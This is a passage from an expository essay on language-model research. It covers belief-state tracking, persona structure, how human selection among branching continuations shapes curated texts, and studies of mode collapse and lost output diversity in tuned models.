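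Those networks had been trained on nothing else. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models do the same with a process they first encounter in the prompt. They gave six open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, the researchers could calculate the belief states from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

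Balcells and colleagues then altered the part of the activations that carried the belief state. The predictions stayed about as good as before when they put in values that matched the correct belief, but became much worse when they put in an unrelated one. This is stronger evidence than finding a pattern, because it suggests that the models use it. However, the researchers chose processes that the models could learn to predict well, and the smallest model did poorly on several of them. A string of the letters F, Q and V is also very different from a story about a doctor.

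*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real prose. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, switching about every 20 tokens to one of the current direction's two neighbours on a ring. A small model trained only on this text could learn the hidden variable only from faint differences in wording. An ideal observer who knows exactly how the text was generated identifies the current direction 76 percent of the time. The best guess from the small model's activations was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for chance.

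The activations matched the ideal observer's belief state with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the match came from recognizing the current style, and a smaller part from learning how the hidden variable moves. The small model still partly tracked a hidden variable in prose.

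### Characters inside networks

None of these experiments had a speaker as its hidden variable. Work on personas has to rely on less exact evidence, because nobody can specify the true probability that each possible person wrote a given text.

Kang and colleagues compared seven open base models with their tuned versions on conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, chats with AI systems and people planning a trip together. If a model matches the mixture of human speakers, real human replies should be about as predictable to it as its own samples. This was roughly true of the base models. For the tuned models, their own replies were very predictable and the human ones much less so, in keeping with their narrower output. The result supports the mixture as a description of what base models write, but leaves open what happens inside them.

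*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) looks for personas inside a model by removing most of its connections and keeping those that matter for a given persona. Different personas depended on different parts of the same pretrained model, and the method can separate opposed personas especially well by maximizing the difference between the parts it keeps. The model therefore already has the capacity for several characters before anyone trains it for them. But a search for parts that produce a persona will tend to find some, so the result doesn't show that the full model uses these parts when it continues a story.

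The most suggestive experiment is *Story Imprinting* (2026), which trained models further on third-person stories about human characters. None of the stories described an AI assistant, yet the assistant then showed some of the characters' traits and habits. This is hard to explain if the assistant and the characters in stories are unrelated inside the network. It fits the persona selection model (Marks et al., 2026), in which a language model first learns to simulate many people and fictional characters, and tuning then selects and refines one of them as the assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a less orderly version, in which tuning assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, possibly including values that nobody intended it to have.

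## Choosing branches and counting what the choice adds

A user who reads eight continuations of the doctor story and extends the most gripping one has influenced what the story is about. In the invented example, 35 percent of continuations had a guilty doctor. A set of eight will include at least one guilty doctor about 97 percent of the time, so a user who prefers that plot will nearly always end up with it. Someone who reads only the finished story can't tell that the rate was 35 percent, and may well conclude that the model tends to write about murder.

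### How a choice conditions the text

When the user generates from the chosen branch, Loom sends the model the text of that path and nothing about the seven rejected texts. The model's next distribution is the same as if the sampler had written the whole path in one run. *The Compleat Cybornaut* notes that GPT models, at least up to GPT-3, do not explicitly distinguish the user's words from their own earlier output. A choice therefore reaches the model through the context, much as a typed sentence would. If the chosen branch mentions a bottle of poison, the next continuations will tend to mention poison too, though the user never typed the word. The guide calls this implicit conditioning and uses janus's name for the whole procedure, "manual iterative rejection sampling".

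Rejection sampling is a way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly, by drawing from an easier distribution and discarding the draws that fail a fixed test. The remaining draws are exact samples from the easier distribution, conditional on passing the test. In a branching interface, the model supplies the draws, a person tests them by hand, and the procedure repeats at every new node.

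A user's test for which text to keep rarely stays fixed, because what users want changes with what they have just read. Even a fixed test gives different results depending on whether the user applies it to whole texts or piece by piece. Suppose half of a model's stories open at a funeral and half at a wedding, and a happy ending follows a funeral 10 percent of the time and a wedding 90 percent of the time. If a user generates whole stories and keeps only the happy ones, 90 percent of the kept stories will open at a wedding. If a user instead keeps whichever opening comes first and regenerates only the ending until it is happy, half of the stories will open at a wedding. Both users end up with only happy stories, compared with half of the stories the model generates without selection.

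A path the user has chosen is no longer a fair sample of the model's output, but the siblings at any one node are still a fair sample of what the model writes after the path to that node, as long as the user generated them at temperature 1 and hasn't deleted any.

### Bits of selection

A user who picks one of eight continuations supplies at most 3 bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers, so 60 such choices supply at most 180 bits. The user can keep a particular continuation only if it is among the eight, and the chance of that is at most eight times its chance in a single draw. One choice therefore makes any text at most eight times as likely as it would be from the model alone, and 60 choices make it at most 8⁶⁰, or 2¹⁸⁰, times as likely.

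For comparison, a text of 1,500 tokens with an average surprise of 3 bits per token (an invented but plausible figure) has a total surprise of 4,500 bits. If all 50,257 tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary were equally likely at every position, the total would be about 23,400 bits, so the model's predictions remove about 18,900. The sampler's random draws and the user's choices together supply the remaining 4,500 bits, and the user supplies at most 180 of them, or 4 percent.

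Four percent of the bits can still determine what a text is about, because most of the 4,500 bits go into wording, names and other details that hardly affect the subject. If one continuation in a thousand turns to a certain subject, selecting it takes about 10 bits. The context then keeps the text on that subject, so the curator needs few more bits to keep it there. Twenty bits are enough to single out one possibility among a million. A curator with 180 bits can determine the subject, tone, argument and ending with most of them left over, provided that the model offers suitable candidates along the way.

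The 180 bits are a ceiling for any single text, and the average effect is smaller. Suppose that the user ranks all possible continuations in a fixed order and always keeps the best of n. Give each continuation its percentile u in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives n·uⁿ⁻¹, the factor by which the choice raises the probability of a text at percentile u. The average of the logarithm of this factor, over the texts the user ends up keeping, is

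ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the curated distribution from the original one. For n = 8 it is 2.079 − 0.875 = 1.204 nats, or about 1.74 bits.

| Continuations to choose from | Bits to name one | Average bits added by keeping the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
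| 4 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 1.74 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 |

The average would reach 3 bits only if the kept text always came from the top eighth of everything the model might write, but the best of eight random draws falls there only 66 percent of the time. No other way of choosing one from eight adds more on average, because no rule can choose a text from a given group more often than that group appears among the eight. Sixty choices therefore add at most about 104 bits on average. The formula assumes that no two continuations tie. The choice adds less when some of the eight are identical, as often happens with very short continuations.

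Frequent small choices add far more than a few large ones. A user who reads 100 continuations adds at most 5.2 bits by choosing among all of them at one node, and about 23 bits by choosing among five at each of 20 nodes. The second approach is close to how janus describes working, with fewer than five continuations per node on average, occasionally more than 100, and a new branch point usually within a paragraph.

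Counting siblings misses some of the choices a user makes in a tree. Someone who keeps the first forty words of a continuation and splits it there has also chosen a stopping place, and if there were 100 possible places, that choice can add up to 6.6 bits. Going back to an earlier node after ten disappointing levels is also a choice, between whole paths. Typed words can add the most. Each typed token adds its surprise, which the user can read from a display that covers the prompt. A typed token to which the model gave a probability of 0.001 adds 10 bits, more than three choices from eight, and a typed sentence of 20 tokens at 3 bits each adds as much as 20 of those choices.

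In a comment on an online interview in which GPT-3 had written one side, a forum user also proposed measuring curation in bits. The user argued that the right measure of GPT-3's impressiveness was the divergence between the texts that people publish and the texts it would produce alone. At each step of the proposed protocol, the writer divides all possible continuations into two halves of equal probability, then either chooses a half, which counts as one bit, or flips a coin, which counts as zero. A choice among four options, such as three new paragraphs and a return to the previous position, would then count as two bits. Nobody can divide all possible paragraphs this way, so in practice one counts samples. But counting a coin flip as zero is sensible, since a writer who doesn't care which paragraph comes next adds nothing by picking one.

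*Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* similarly counts the bits that went into a picture made with the image generator Midjourney. It allows about 13 bits for the 9,000 earlier ratings that had adapted the generator to the user's taste, 9 for a reference style, 20 for a prompt of some forty characters, 20 for five to ten rounds of picking from four samples, and 3 for retouching and a final setting. The total is under 65 bits. An ordinary blog illustration, the first result from a prompt of one to three words, has fewer than 10 bits. The essay treats all these figures as upper bounds, because anyone who knows the user could partly predict the choices.

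Its remark about badly drawn hands also applies to text. Rejecting pictures with mangled hands wastes a quarter of a bit if 16 percent of samples have the fault. A person curating a weak language model likewise uses many choices to reject nonsense that any reader would reject. Those choices make the text much better but carry almost no information about the person who made them. With a stronger model, the same number of choices can go into subject and style, so a bit count alone doesn't show how personal a text is.

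### When selection looks like a better model

janus began exploring GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, and at first the stories slid quickly into chaos. janus then used a small web application that ran many games in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations at once. Around that time the texts improved so sharply that janus was at some points nearly convinced that the company had upgraded the model, or that it was learning from the sessions. Neither was true. The best of 12 adds only about 2.3 bits on average, but janus was adding them again and again to the same text, and each kept passage raised the quality of the next batch.

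The stories also began to refer to how they were being written. One character described a "Loom of Time" that wove possible futures together, and when janus pursued the idea in another branch, an operating manual for the loom appeared in the story. janus was sure this could not have happened without the choices made along the way, but also said the manual was a surprise.

Selection can produce this effect from a small tendency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each paragraph has a 2 percent chance of hinting that its world is artificial. A single run of ten paragraphs will contain a hint about 18 percent of the time. A user who generates eight candidates for each paragraph and keeps a hint whenever one appears will get one within ten paragraphs about 80 percent of the time, and later paragraphs will build on it. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, the introduction to a printed collection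 of janus's essays, describes the same effect in two experimental stories. janus steered the models into dreamy, incoherent storylines and then made the incoherence part of the plot, until characters wondered aloud whether an incoherent AI was simulating them. Selection explains these characters well enough without assuming that the model had any awareness of its situation, though a reader who didn't know how they came about might take them as evidence that it did.

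### "Language Ex Machina"

The best-documented case of a heavily curated text is the essay "Language Ex Machina". code-davinci-002, the base model from the Codex series, wrote nearly all of it. janus prompted the model with one heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", and the character that opens a quotation, then chose among its continuations on Loom and occasionally made small edits. janus published the essay about a year later and hid the explanation of its origin behind a spoiler warning.

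The result is a long, learned-sounding essay on language models as machines that dream up worlds. It contains quotations attributed to Richard Feynman and Martin Heidegger that readers judged to be fabricated, dead links, and a story about ancient Greeks who trained a goose to peck at number symbols. Halfway through, a passage also written by the model describes an "analyst" who picks out significant passages and feeds them back to the machine as seeds for new text, which is a fair account of how the essay was produced.

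Several people told janus that the essay was among the most profound things they had ever read. Another reader accepted the first sentence of one paragraph and called the rest of that paragraph fog. This reader objected that the invented quotations gave no reason to trust anything else in the essay, and that selection can find something in a heap of text only if it is there. The reader still thought so three years later. Other readers guessed the truth from the quotations or the dead links, and one had taken the style for ordinary academic philosophy. janus replied to the critic that such a text makes sense only to someone who reads it receptively. That may be so, but a receptive reader also supplies meaning, and neither janus nor the admirers proposed a way to tell which meaning was already in the text.

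A more sympathetic reader thought the essay's art came mainly from a person, since a person had judged every passage. janus agreed and called the content "very much due to me", despite having typed hardly any of it. The prompt had never contained the ideas, but janus had gone looking for certain concepts, knew roughly what they would look like, and thought most of the ideas were janus's own or too close to be a coincidence. janus considered one idea new, a comparison between the random draws of a sampler and the random outcomes of quantum measurements, each of which adds detail to a world that would otherwise have none. These claims are compatible, because a person can recognize a good idea without having been able to think of it, and picking it out of a few candidates takes only a few bits of information.

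The essay shows that code-davinci-002 could keep up an elaborate academic manner for pages, invent plausible sources, and produce passages like these often enough for one person to find them by reading. It can't show how often the model produced them, and it is very weak evidence that the model had any tendency of its own to write about simulation or about itself, because janus was looking for those subjects. The choice of subject, the thread that runs through the sections and the absence of long dull stretches are better evidence about janus than about the model. It is hard to tell from the finished text whether the vagueness in some paragraphs comes from the model or from a curator who liked it. Uncurated continuations of the same heading would help, as would a second curator starting from it with different interests.

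### Keeping a record of the choices

Most of these doubts would be easier to settle with a full record of the tree. Loom saves rejected siblings along with the chosen ones, so the main danger is that users will delete dull branches to make the tree easier to navigate. Those branches are the only evidence of how typical the interesting ones were. The record should also mark every word the user typed and every place where the user cut a continuation short, since both add bits that a later reader can't otherwise see. After Inframethodology (2022), a writing coach's blog, reported on a GPT-3-assisted writing experiment, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested in the comments that its author provide the prompts and the completions. A report should include at least these, and for a branching text the completions include the ones the author didn't use.

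Anyone who publishes a curated text should say how many continuations they generated, including entire batches they discarded. The GPT-3 interview shows why. When asked, its author said they had often generated several replies and kept the best. One reader felt misled because curation had hidden GPT-3's inability to stay coherent over a long text. Another had assumed the replies were cherry-picked and saw no need for a notice. The author then posted five unselected replies to each of two prompts. One reply was just "Yes", and another drifted into recommending a book. Readers learned more about GPT-3 from these ten replies than from the polished interview. If the curator reports the number of continuations for each choice, a reader can also add up the bits to get an upper limit on how much the curator's choices contributed.

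A user who wants to learn about the model should write down the criterion for choosing among continuations before reading them. Suppose there are 20 different things the user would find striking, each with a 2 percent chance of appearing in any one continuation. Ten continuations will then contain at least one of them about 98 percent of the time, so someone who decides what is remarkable only after reading will nearly always find something to report, whatever the model is like. With a criterion set in advance, such as "the narrator states that the world is a simulation", it is possible that no continuation will meet it, and a second reader can apply it to the same texts.

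Exploring a tree and collecting evidence from it should be separate steps. During exploration the user can choose freely, raise the temperature, edit and follow hunches, because the purpose is to find something worth testing. The test needs new continuations from a fixed point, all of them read and counted (how many depends on the size of the effect). The count must exclude the batch in which the user first noticed the pattern, because noticing it there makes the pattern look more common than it is. If an outcome has a true probability of 5 percent, it will make up 12.5 percent of the continuations, on average, in batches of ten that contain it at least once. New continuations from the end of a curated path show what the model does after that path. To learn whether the model would get there unaided, the user has to start again from the original prompt.

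## Comparing two models by their continuations: the case of mode collapse

A user can compare two models by generating a batch of continuations from each on the same prompt and reading the batches side by side. In 2022 janus did this with OpenAI's base model davinci and the tuned model text-davinci-002, and also looked at the token probabilities. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that the tuned model's output concentrated on a few very similar continuations. The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator that tends to get stuck producing the same few outputs. Other researchers have since tested most of janus's observations, so the case is useful for judging how far first impressions can be trusted.

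### Nearly the same answer every time

At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 answered the question "are bugs real?" with almost the same text on every run, saying that the question has no one answer and that each person must decide. Many of the tokens had a probability above 99 percent, and "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same template. Answers from davinci to the bug question varied widely. Token probabilities account for the difference. If every token in a 40-token reply has a probability of 0.99, the model produces that exact reply in 67 percent of runs. If every token has a probability of 0.5, it does so about once in a trillion runs.

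janus first guessed that the tuning data had taught the model a stock reply to controversial questions. A story made this explanation look too simple. It was a "greentext", a clipped first-person style from the message board 4chan, about a lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA hires. In one continuation after another, the narrator walked out when the story had barely begun, and new branches from a slightly later point ended the same way. The tuning data can't have contained many stories like this one, so the narrowness seemed to have spread to kinds of text that the tuning didn't cover.

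Questions and instructions, which resemble the tuning data, were very likely to cause mode collapse, and so were prompts that allowed the model to copy an earlier passage. On some other prompts, text-davinci-002's continuations varied almost as much as a base model's.

### A favourite random number

Judging whether eight replies are "nearly the same" is subjective, but a random number has a known correct distribution. janus gave both models a short exchange asking for a random integer between 0 and 100 and read the probabilities for the number. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When janus changed the prompt entirely, the most likely number often changed too, usually to 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10 to 70 percent.

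Entropy puts a size on this. A uniform choice from 101 numbers has an entropy of log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits. If one number has half the probability and the other 100 share the rest evenly, each of those has 0.005, and the entropy is

0.5 × log₂ 2 + 100 × 0.005 × log₂ 200 = 0.50 + 3.82 = 4.32 bits.

A choice among 20 equally likely options has an entropy of about 4.3 bits. If the model's favourite number has a probability of only 10 percent, the entropy is still 6.45 bits, even though that number comes up ten times as often as it should. A mild favourite can therefore be hard to detect from entropy alone, even when it is obvious in a list of the top tokens.

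People have favourites when they name a "random" number, so a model that predicts human text might be right to have one too. To rule out this explanation, janus wrote prompts in which someone only reports the roll of a fair die. On these prompts, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. It did much better when the prompt imitated a Python session, where it gave a flatter distribution than davinci.

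### Higher temperatures

Several people suggested to janus that tuning had merely lowered the model's effective temperature. If so, raising the sampling temperature would restore the variety. On the bug question, a temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9, the samples still followed the usual answer at first, but soon turned into nonsense.

This can happen, for example, if the usual token has a probability of 0.99, one sensible alternative has 0.0099, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.0001 equally.

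| Temperature | Usual token | Sensible alternative | All nonsensical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 1.9 | 41.4% | 3.7% | 54.9% |

Raising the temperature adds the most probability to the nonsensical tokens together, because there are so many of them. The sensible alternative stays below 5 percent at every temperature. Restoring it would require distinguishing the unlikely tokens that make sense from those that don't, which changing the temperature can't do.

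### Altered sentences that drift back

In the last test, janus changed a few words in text-davinci-002's temperature-0 answer to a version of the bug question and generated the rest again. The first edit changed "since there" to "since bugs". The new text fit the change, then ended almost as before, leaving the decision to the individual. A second edit inserted the claim that people who think bugs are real mistake shadows for substance, but the final sentence still matched the original word for word. After several more edits, one answer concluded instead that bugs are probably real. janus called the recurring endings attractors because the text keeps returning to them after edits.

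A token-probability display can't show an attractor because it describes a single path. High probabilities along that path mean that the model will rarely leave it, but an attractor depends on whether the text returns after leaving. Two models could write the usual answer with identical probabilities at every token, and so have identical displays. After the same edit, the first might return to the usual ending in 95 of 100 continuations and the second in 5. Only new continuations of the edited text, which a branching interface can generate, distinguish the two models.

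janus's version of the test was a small one. At temperature 0 each edit gives only one continuation, which can't show how often sampled texts would return. janus had not found similar endings in the base model, even at low temperatures, but this was an impression from long use and not a count. janus also thought that text-davinci-002 looked more like an agent with a goal than a simulator of possible worlds, without knowing what to make of that. A return to the same ending after interference does look purposeful. But a model with a strong habit of closing its answers in one way would behave identically, and these edits cannot separate the two.

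### The wrong cause

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer. Several credible sources then told janus that OpenAI had instead trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to predict responses that human raters had scored highly.

janus had discussed the behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had objected. Neither instrument could have revealed the mistake, since probabilities and continuations show what a model does and not how its developer trained it. The observations themselves did not depend on the explanation, and janus left them as they were.

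janus mentioned another flaw in the comparison in a footnote. OpenAI had probably made text-davinci-002 by tuning code-davinci-002, not davinci, so some of the differences between davinci and text-davinci-002 might have come from pretraining. This probably mattered little for the random numbers, because code-davinci-002's predictions were usually very similar to davinci's.

janus still thought that RLHF could cause mode collapse too, partly because of a story from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. The company had once trained a GPT model too hard against a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories then always ended up at a wedding party. Usually the plot led there by plausible steps, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began a new one about a wedding. This is a second-hand account, and OpenAI had only tried prompts from a fiction dataset.

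### A replication and an objection

In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* repeated some of the tests with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found that it did not collapse to 97. On four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models. The API returned only some of the probabilities, so the post plotted each entropy with a bar showing its highest possible value.

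The greentext result also looked less special at a temperature of 0.3, where the narrator left in six of the ten davinci continuations listed in the post. Three of the others fell into repetition. But a temperature of 0.3 turns a twofold difference in probability between two tokens into a tenfold one, so it can make a base model look collapsed when it isn't. The choice of number prompts also helped the tuned models. Two of the four imitated a computer session, and janus had already found that text-davinci-002 did well on a prompt of that kind.

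The post gave a reason to expect less collapse from RLHF than from supervised fine-tuning. RLHF usually includes a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for moving away from the base model's distribution, which also limits how far the entropy can fall. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty.

Gwern, an independent writer on AI, disagreed in the comments, arguing that text-davinci-003 was obviously narrower than text-davinci-002 to anyone who used both. Gwern had spent several hours trying to write Japanese waka verse with text-davinci-003 without getting one usable poem, while text-davinci-002 varied its topics easily. Gwern suspected that the measurement was misleading. A grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have many equally good moves at every turn that all lead to a win. Similarly, a model may have many ways to word each sentence of a story that always ends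 at a wedding.

Average next-token entropy barely reflects whether a model's stories all end the same way. Suppose a model writes 200-token stories with an average entropy of 2 bits per token, or 400 bits in total, and every story ends at a wedding. A second model varies its wording just as much but also chooses among 16 equally likely endings, which adds log₂ 16 = 4 bits and raises the average to 2.02 bits per token. Someone who read ten stories from each model would notice the difference in endings at once, but the difference in entropy would be too small to notice on a graph.

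Gwern proposed comparing whole texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The replication's author had already tried this and given up because the embeddings placed plainly similar completions far apart. So in 2023 the evidence on one side was readers' impressions, and on the other a measurement that might have been of the wrong thing.

### Random numbers in many models

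West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, held the base model constant to avoid confusion about which one to use. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions of each, and collected 1,500 random integers from 0 to 10 from every model. The tuned models strongly favored 7. The base models were much closer to uniform, though 7 was their most common answer too.

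When asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned models spread their choices more evenly but almost never repeated one. With eleven numbers to choose from, a truly random sequence of ten has no repeats only about once in 650 tries. The most common number of repetitions was three in the truly random sequences and the base models' sequences, but zero for all the tuned models. Counting how often each number appears overall would not have revealed this difference.

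Counting samples is unnecessary if the weights are public. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability of each number by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens and the probability that the model then stops. Ansari also measured the total variation distance from the uniform distribution, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. In the example where 97 has half the probability, this distance is 0.49.

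In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model's distribution was further from uniform. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966 in Gemma 3 4B, whose tuned version gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. The smallest increase, in SmolLM2 1.7B, was from 0.145 to 0.260. The tuned models almost never chose the first or last number in the range and, unlike the base models, they avoided multiples of 10. For numbers from 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 42, in 13 of 33 tests of tuned models.

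The number 97 was therefore a quirk of text-davinci-002, so looking for it in another model was the wrong way to replicate the result. The underlying observation has held up very well. So has the easily overlooked 2022 observation that text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's. In Ansari's tables for the range 1 to 30, the favourite number is the same before and after tuning in only 3 of the 15 pairs.

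Ansari gave the base models a prompt with two worked examples and the tuned models a chat instruction. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, but larger commercial models behave similarly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, and 78 percent of 200 replies were 42. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 percent of replies.

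These studies also support janus on temperature. West and Potts raised the temperature of the tuned 8-billion-parameter models, to as much as 3, until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models were still less uniform over the valid numbers, because much of the added probability went to answers that weren't valid numbers. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between options with stated probabilities such as 70 and 30 percent. On some of these tasks, the logprobs of the top two answers differed by more than 14. A 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 14 / 0.85, or 16.5, and the API's maximum is 2. Gwern's summary page, *Generative AI mode collapse*, lists the loss of a working temperature setting as one of the practical drawbacks.

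### How many ways a text can continue

Numbers are a special case because the whole answer fits into one or two tokens. For ordinary text, Yang, Li and Holtzman (*LLM Probability Concentration*, 2025) measured the branching factor, which is the number of equally likely options that would give the same average entropy per token. They sampled 50 outputs per prompt at temperature 1, keeping only the most likely tokens that together held 90 percent of the probability at each step. The tasks included news, stories and multiple-choice questions.

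Tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. The reduction could be much larger at the beginning of a text, for example from 12 to 1.2 (3.58 to 0.26 bits). Readers of sibling continuations expect the largest differences in the first tokens, so a tree from a tuned model can look like a single trunk with small variations.

Two models should be compared at the same position in the text, because the branching factor tends to fall as a text gets longer, even in base models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued, in both base and tuned models. A model's own output seems to be enough to narrow its options.

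### Different words, same meaning

Gwern's objection was about meaning, which two studies from 2026 measured. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3, from the base model through each stage of tuning. They generated 16 outputs for every prompt in 15 tasks, then measured how much the wording varied and how far apart the outputs' embeddings were. The embedding method had failed in 2023.

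The average distance in meaning fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two fully tuned versions, while the variety of the wording stayed about the same or increased. The change was clearest in story writing, where, in one tuned version, the score for wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and the score for meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This matches the pattern Gwern described, in which the words change each time but the story stays the same. The replication could have measured next-token entropy correctly and still missed this pattern.

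Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, looked at the content directly. They had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time", used another language model to label each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features, and calculated the entropy of the labels across stories. They tested Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion. The variety of the stories increased with model size among base models but decreased with size among tuned models. If that trend continues, collapse in today's leading models may be worse than in the ones janus studied. Nobody outside the companies that make those models can check, because the companies don't release the base versions.

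Less variety is not always a loss, because on tasks with checkable answers some of the base model's variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 percent of the decline in variety remained on a set of programming problems and 83 percent on a test of following instructions. Stories have no correct answers to count, so the trade between variety and quality is harder to judge. The tuned models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons judged by another model. West and Potts had people compare short poems by base and tuned models. In contests on four topics, the base model's poems won every time for originality and never for pleasantness.

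### Which stage of tuning does it

The 2023 replication attributed mode collapse more to supervised fine-tuning than to RLHF. Several open projects have since published a model after each stage of tuning, so researchers can see which stages reduce variety. The usual order is supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning. The table combines three studies that use different measures.

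| Model and measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, distance from a requested distribution | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| An open RLHF project, branching factor in stories | 4.05 | 2.35 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Olmo 3 Think, variety of meaning (base = 100) | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, variety of meaning (base = 100) | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |

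The first row comes from Jang and colleagues, the second from Yang and colleagues, and the last two from Karouzos and colleagues. In the second row, reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning without DPO in between.

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest single loss in three of the four rows, and in the first it caused about as much loss as DPO. The ranking varied in Yang and colleagues' own tests of OLMo-2, where supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor more than DPO in the 7-billion-parameter model (42 percent against 21) but less in the 13-billion-parameter one (15 percent against 26). Reinforcement learning on its own did little, and when Olmo 3's developers applied it directly to the base model, the result kept 93 percent of the variety. But that training rewarded checkable results, such as correct answers in mathematics, rather than human preferences, so it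 doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse.

The training data seem to matter at least as much as the method. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep fall in the Think version to its supervised data, which came from only two other models. Springer and colleagues found that more tuning examples made a model's output less varied. Jang and colleagues found that Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, whose public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, also got worse at random choices after tuning. Further training alone did not cause the decline, since a version of Qwen2.5 with much more pretraining on code did about as well as the base model. janus was therefore right that something in tuning causes collapse, but wrong about what it was in text-davinci-002. The replication identified that cause correctly but was too quick to doubt that RLHF models collapse.

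*Verbalized Sampling* presents a theory of why preference training would narrow a model. Its starting point is that people who rate responses prefer familiar text. Among 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, they tended to rate the one that a base model found more probable as more helpful. Let α be the strength of this bias and β the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model's distribution. Among responses that are equally good, the ideal result of RLHF is then

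tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Since γ is greater than 1, this has the same effect as lowering the base model's temperature. The penalty the replication relied on reduces the narrowing, because a larger β brings γ closer to 1, but does not prevent it.

When models are asked for random numbers, all answers are equally good, so the theory predicts that the base model's favourite will stay the favourite after tuning and that a temperature of γ will restore the original distribution. Both predictions fail, since the favourite changed in 12 of Ansari's 15 pairs and higher temperatures did not make the tuned models' answers uniform. Some of the changes may come from the different prompts that Ansari gave to base and tuned models. Still, a bias towards typical text is at most part of the explanation, and janus's objection to the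 temperature theory applies to this version too.

### Getting the variety back with a prompt

The same paper proposes a remedy that needs no access to the model's weights. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. For creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests and recovered about 67 percent of the base model's diversity. The gain may come from asking for a list rather than from the probabilities, since a list alone does about as well. In tests for *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking GPT-4o for up to 100 answers gave a coverage score of 92.8 percent without the request for probabilities and 87.2 percent with it. Llama 8B scored 92.4 percent without it and 93.8 percent with it. Springer and colleagues found that requests for several varied stories at once also helped, but did not bring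 tuned models up to the level of base models.

Jang and colleagues found a sharper version of the same effect. When they asked GPT-4o to draw one answer at a time from a stated distribution, the error was at least 0.43 under every prompt they tried, but it was 0.03 when they asked the model to describe the distribution or list examples. They also compared GPT-4o's answers with real people's answers to opinion surveys. Asking once for the distribution of answers gave an error of 0.22, while asking 100 times, with the model playing a different person each time, gave 0.46. The tuned model seems to retain information about the range of possible answers that no longer shows in its separate replies.

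When a model writes five jokes in one reply, each joke depends on the earlier ones and on the instruction to produce several, so they are not equivalent to five separate samples in a tree. They show what the model can write, but not how often a user who asks for one joke would get each of them. The model also writes the probabilities beside the jokes as text, so they do not come from the next-token distribution that a token-probability display reads.

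### Attractors since 2022

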